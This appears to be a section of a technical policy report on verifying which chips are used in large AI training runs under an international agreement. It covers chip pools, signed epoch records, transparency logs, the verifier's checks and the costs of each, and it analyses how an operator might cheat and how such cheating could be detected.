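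Boundary monitoring requires no paperwork for repairs, but it can't establish how many chips are inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification of total chip use at declared clusters. According to its notes, power draw, heat and network bandwidth measured from outside give only "some clues". Reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the network between the accelerators to capture the data used in the computation itself.

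### A slow pool with fast views inside it

The pool and the views have different weaknesses, so a regulator could use both. The pool would list every AI chip at the site, and outsiders would approve each change to it, perhaps once a day. The views would list the chips in use for a run, and the operator's software would record them automatically. A chip could appear in a view only if the current pool included it.

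This division gives outsiders time to examine the changes that matter most to them. At the replacement rate above, a daily pool update would contain one or two chips, and the regulator could ask to see each dead chip. The division also limits the damage from a slow or hostile approver. If a foreign government stopped approving pool changes, the operator would lose about 110 GPUs in 90 days, or 0.1% of the cluster. If that government also had to approve every view, failed replicas could not return. The run would lose its first replica within about 18 minutes and probably all 12 within half a day.

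Accounting for the idle chips would require every chip in the pool to have exactly one status at any time: assigned to a named run, on standby, doing other declared work, under repair, or silent. The epoch records would cover chips assigned to a run, and the daily pool update would cover the rest. A chip listed in two runs at once would be immediately obvious.

The regulator would still have to test whether the listed chips exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose a government registry of chips and their owners. Officials would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If 500 of 98,000 chips had gone missing, the number of requests $n$ needed for a 95% chance of asking for at least one of them would satisfy

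$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{500}{98{,}000}\right)^n \ge 0.95,$$

which gives about 590 requests, or six or seven a day over 90 days. That need not interrupt the run any further. With 80 failures a day among 12 replicas, each replica goes offline every three or four hours anyway, and a technician could remove the requested GPU then.

Inspectors could also visit, but they should do more than count servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had helped smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas with the missing servers' serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first check and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

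### What an epoch record would contain

The record below is a suggested design that combines parts of the systems in the table. Nobody has built it. The sizes assume 12 replicas, 32-byte hashes and identifiers, and 64-byte signatures.

| Field | Content | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Run and epoch | Run identifier and epoch number | 40 |
| Previous record | Hash of the record before | 32 |
| Pool | Hash of the approved pool in force | 32 |
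| Devices and roles | Merkle root of the list, and the number of devices | 40 |
| Replicas | Status of each replica and the step from which it contributes | 108 |
| Joins and departures | Identifier, position and stated reason, for up to eight GPUs | 320 |
| Steps | Last step committed in the previous epoch, and first step of this one | 16 |
| Setup | Hash of the software versions and the division of work | 32 |
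| Evidence | Merkle root of attestation reports, statements and work logs | 32 |
| Approval | Identifier and signature of whoever admitted the new devices | 96 |
| Signatures | The operator and the lead GPU of each replica | 1,248 |
| **Total** | | **1,996** |

The operator would write each epoch's record when the epoch begins, so the epoch's last step would have to go in the next record. Normally an epoch's first step would be one higher than the last step committed before it. If the whole cluster lost power and restarted from a checkpoint, the step number would go back, and the record would have to identify the checkpoint by its hash.

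Each leaf of the Merkle tree would contain a GPU's permanent identifier, its place in a replica, and whether it is responding. A separate field would give the status of each replica, because one failure takes 8,192 GPUs offline. A single entry, "replica 0 waiting for repair", can then cover all the healthy GPUs in that replica. The evidence would be too large to include in the record, so the operator would store it and the record would contain a commitment to it.

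The operator would then register each record with a service that it doesn't control. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard way to do this. A company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks it against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The standard focuses on software but can also cover statements about hardware, and Microsoft documents a similar signing service. The receipt proves that the service registered the statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true, so for an epoch record, something like the CCF application suggested earlier would also have to check the membership change itself.

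After a training run ends, the last epoch record could link the finished model to the chips used to train it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims that accompany a model and describe how a developer trained it. The claims include the accelerator type and the start and end times, but no list of devices. Adding the 32-byte hash of the last epoch record would commit the developer to the cluster's full membership history.

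### One server replacement, and who signs for the dead machine

Suppose the server in the noon example belongs to replica 0 of a cluster like Meta's. It dies during step 99, in epoch 210.

1. **The neighbors notice.** In Meta's system, gradients travel around a ring, so each of the eight dead GPUs had two direct neighbors in other replicas. After 60 seconds, the servers of those 16 neighbors sign statements that data stopped arriving.
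2. **Epoch 211 begins.** The 11 healthy replicas agree to repeat step 99. The new record lists the eight GPUs as silent and replica 0 as waiting for repair. It gives 98 as the last committed step and 99 as the first step of the epoch. The operator and the 11 healthy leads sign.
3. **The regulator sends a challenge.** It addresses fresh nonces to the eight silent GPUs. An answer would show that at least one of them is running somewhere.
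4. **The spare attests.** Its eight GPUs sign reports with a nonce derived from record 211 and a random value from the ledger. The ledger's code checks that the GPUs are in the pool and not in another run, and then signs the approval.
5. **Epoch 212 begins.** The record adds the spare's GPUs and gives 119 as the last committed step and 120 as the first of the epoch. Replica 0 sends zeros in step 120, so the record lists it as contributing from step 121. All 12 leads sign.
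6. **The old server gets a final status.** If it works after a reboot, its GPUs attest again and become standbys. If not, they stay silent until an inspector has seen them and the regulator removes them from the pool.

The neighbors sign a statement that the server has gone silent, the operator signs the reason, and the regulator signs only when it has the hardware. None of these signatures proves that the server died, so "silent" is a better entry than "failed" for the first few hours.

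The neighbors' statements also depend on software. Salpekar and colleagues leave the handling of connections and errors to each server's CPU, so the statement would come from there, and the verifier would need evidence that the server was running approved code. The GPUs can't easily sign such statements themselves because today's NVIDIA chips sign attestation reports, not free text. A workaround would be to use a hash of the statement as the report's nonce. The signature would then show that a genuine chip was running and that someone had passed it the hash, but not that the statement was true.

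### The verifier's checks, in order

A verifier should begin with the checks that need only the records and leave those that require the operator's help for last:

1. Compare the previous-record hash with the last accepted record, and confirm that the epoch number is one higher.
2. Check the ledger's receipt and note when the record first appeared.
3. Check the signatures. More than half of the previous epoch's healthy replicas should have signed.
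4. Apply the joins and departures to the previous list, and confirm that the result has the stated Merkle root and number of devices.
5. Confirm that every listed device is in the current pool and that no other run lists it.
6. Check the new devices' certificates, firmware and nonces against the original evidence.
7. Confirm that the steps follow on from the previous epoch and that every replica listed as contributing has moved forward in its training data.
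8. For each departure, look for the neighbors' statements, challenge the missing GPUs, and add the time they spend outside the run to a running total.
9. Choose some steps at random and ask the operator to repeat part of the work.

If nothing survives a power failure, the third check can't work, and the verifier must rely on the checkpoint and the ledger. For the ninth, Scher and Thiergart describe a useful addition in which individual chips occasionally save or hash the piece of the model in their memory, ideally with a signature. The verifier could compare the results with the declared training history and expose a listed GPU that was holding something else. They estimate the technique is one to five years away.

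### What the records would cost

With 80 failures a day and two view changes for each, a 90-day run would produce

$$80 \times 2 \times 90 = 14{,}400\ \text{records},$$

or one every nine minutes. The other option is a record for each 20-second step, which gives about 389,000 if the run never stalls.

| What the verifier stores | One record per view change | One record per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full lists of 98,000 identifiers | 45 GB | 1.2 TB |
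| Epoch records with roots and changes | 29 MB | 0.8 GB |
| Merkle roots only | 0.5 MB | 12 MB |

The second row offers the best tradeoff. A verifier with the first full list could rebuild every later one from the changes. With only the roots, it would need a 17-hash proof from the operator to check one GPU in one epoch, and about 8 megabytes of proofs to follow that GPU through all 14,400 epochs. These proofs can show that a GPU was on a list, but not that it was missing. To prove absence, the operator would need a second tree sorted by identifier, where it could show that the entries just before and after the GPU's expected position are adjacent.

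A record for every step would be mostly repetition, because about 96% of the lists would match the one before. The work does change at every step, and the evidence field could commit to hashes of the files in which Meta's system tracks it. That would add 12 megabytes over the run.

Longer-lasting signatures would take more storage. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for firmware updates, and the argument is at least as strong for a record that governments might dispute in 20 years. ML-DSA-44, a standardized quantum-resistant scheme, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. With 14 signatures, a record would grow to about 35 kilobytes and the whole history to about 500 megabytes.

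The attestation reports take up the most space. If a report with its certificates is 10 kilobytes, the reports of 57,600 replacement GPUs would total about 580 megabytes. If all 8,192 GPUs attested again whenever their replica returned, the total would be about 590 gigabytes. An operator could easily store that, and a regulator could check a random sample. At a tenth of a millisecond per signature, a single processor could check all the signatures on the 14,400 records in about 20 seconds.

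### Signing outside the training path

Most of this could happen while training continues. Salpekar and colleagues already collect traces from every GPU in the background, keep them in the servers' ordinary memory, and report no effect on training speed. An epoch record needs much less data than those traces. The leads' processors could sign it after the replicas agree on the new membership, without making the GPUs wait.

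Mih (2026) describes a suitable arrangement in an internet draft. The operator keeps its own append-only log and periodically signs a checkpoint (a summary of the log's state, not a saved model). It sends the checkpoint to an outside witness. The witness confirms that the checkpoint is consistent with earlier ones and keeps or countersigns it. If the connection failed, the run could continue and the operator could submit the waiting records later.

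The spare can attest during replica 0's ten-minute repair, so attestation would probably hold up training only when the whole cluster restarts.

If the records only need to arrive within, say, ten minutes, the operator could train for 30 steps with an unapproved chip before anyone noticed. Preventing that would require control over the chips' keys, as in FlexHEG. The returning replica would then have to wait for approval, but the 11 others would not.

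### Five attempts to cheat

**An omitted chip.** None of the nine checks would reliably catch a GPU that the operator never listed. If the GPU worked on the declared run, the run might seem too fast for the listed hardware, but this would be obvious only if the operator had omitted a huge number of GPUs. Meta's GPUs each performed about 450 trillion operations a second, while an H100's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion, so in theory 45,000 listed GPUs could do the work of 98,304. If the unlisted GPU worked on a separate run, the declared run's speed would not reveal it.

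Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. An epoch record helps mainly with verifying declared uses. To rule out undeclared ones, they suggest methods including power sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Small omissions would be hard to detect with power sensors, since 500 extra GPUs would raise the consumption of Meta's cluster by only about 0.5%.

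**A false departure.** Suppose the operator disconnects a healthy server and reports it dead. The neighbors would truthfully sign that it had gone silent, and the operator could block the regulator's challenge. The fifth check would catch the lie if the server then appeared in another declared run. Otherwise, only the running total in the eighth check would limit the cheating. If the regulator questioned only totals above 0.7% of GPU-hours, the figure estimated earlier for ByteRobust's evictions, the operator could still divert the equivalent of 690 GPUs without being questioned. At Meta's speed, those GPUs would perform about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days, or 2.4% of a legal limit of $10^{26}$.

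Petrie and Aarne propose that chips in secure enclosures should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses one. With 80 failures a day, nobody could investigate each missed signal immediately. But inspectors could visit the repair area at random times and confirm that the servers that had stopped signaling were there and switched off.

In a **fork**, the operator shows the regulator and a treaty partner different versions of epoch 211. Each version would pass the first check, since both follow from record 210. The third check would stop the fork only if protected hardware kept the leads from signing both versions. Comparing the two records would expose the fork. *VCT* (2026) points out, for a system that records conversations with language models, that two different states with valid signatures are evidence the signer can't disown. According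 to *Fortress* (2026), existing transparency systems eventually detect such forks, either with a trusted bulletin board or by having participants exchange what they have seen.

Witnesses can prevent a fork rather than detect it later. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), a log attaches a collective signature from many witnesses to each summary of its contents. This protects users even when an attacker has blocked their connection to honest servers. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) shows that the witnesses don't need to communicate with one another. Each one only has to refuse to sign any summary that conflicts with those it has already signed. If every record needs signatures from four of five witnesses, a fork would take at least three dishonest witnesses. The regulator and the treaty partner could each be a witness.

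**A copied key.** An operator that extracted a GPU's private key could have software sign as that GPU while the real chip worked elsewhere. The fifth check would detect a key that appeared twice in the lists, but a careful operator would use it only once. The signatures, certificates and nonces would all be valid.

A random return request is a better test. While the real chip is at an embassy, nobody should be able to use its key. If the key is used to sign a record or answer a challenge during that time, someone has copied it. An operator could avoid detection by switching off the copy as soon as the request arrived, and the records would then show no sign of the fraud. The main defense is hardware that makes keys hard to extract. Ansari judges that the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a government with physical access is substantial, though narrowing.

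Suppose that at six o'clock the operator produces a late entry recording that the "dead" server moved to a declared job at one. If the operator inserted the entry between two existing records, the first check would catch it. If the operator added it at the end, the second check would show that it first appeared at six.

The witnesses can make the time precise. The *tlog cosignature* specification defines a signature that includes the time and the root hash of the largest consistent version of the log the witness has seen. If three witnesses signed a root at ten past one and the record isn't under it, those witnesses had not seen the record by then. A network failure could also delay an honest record, so the regulator would need a rule for how many late records to accept.
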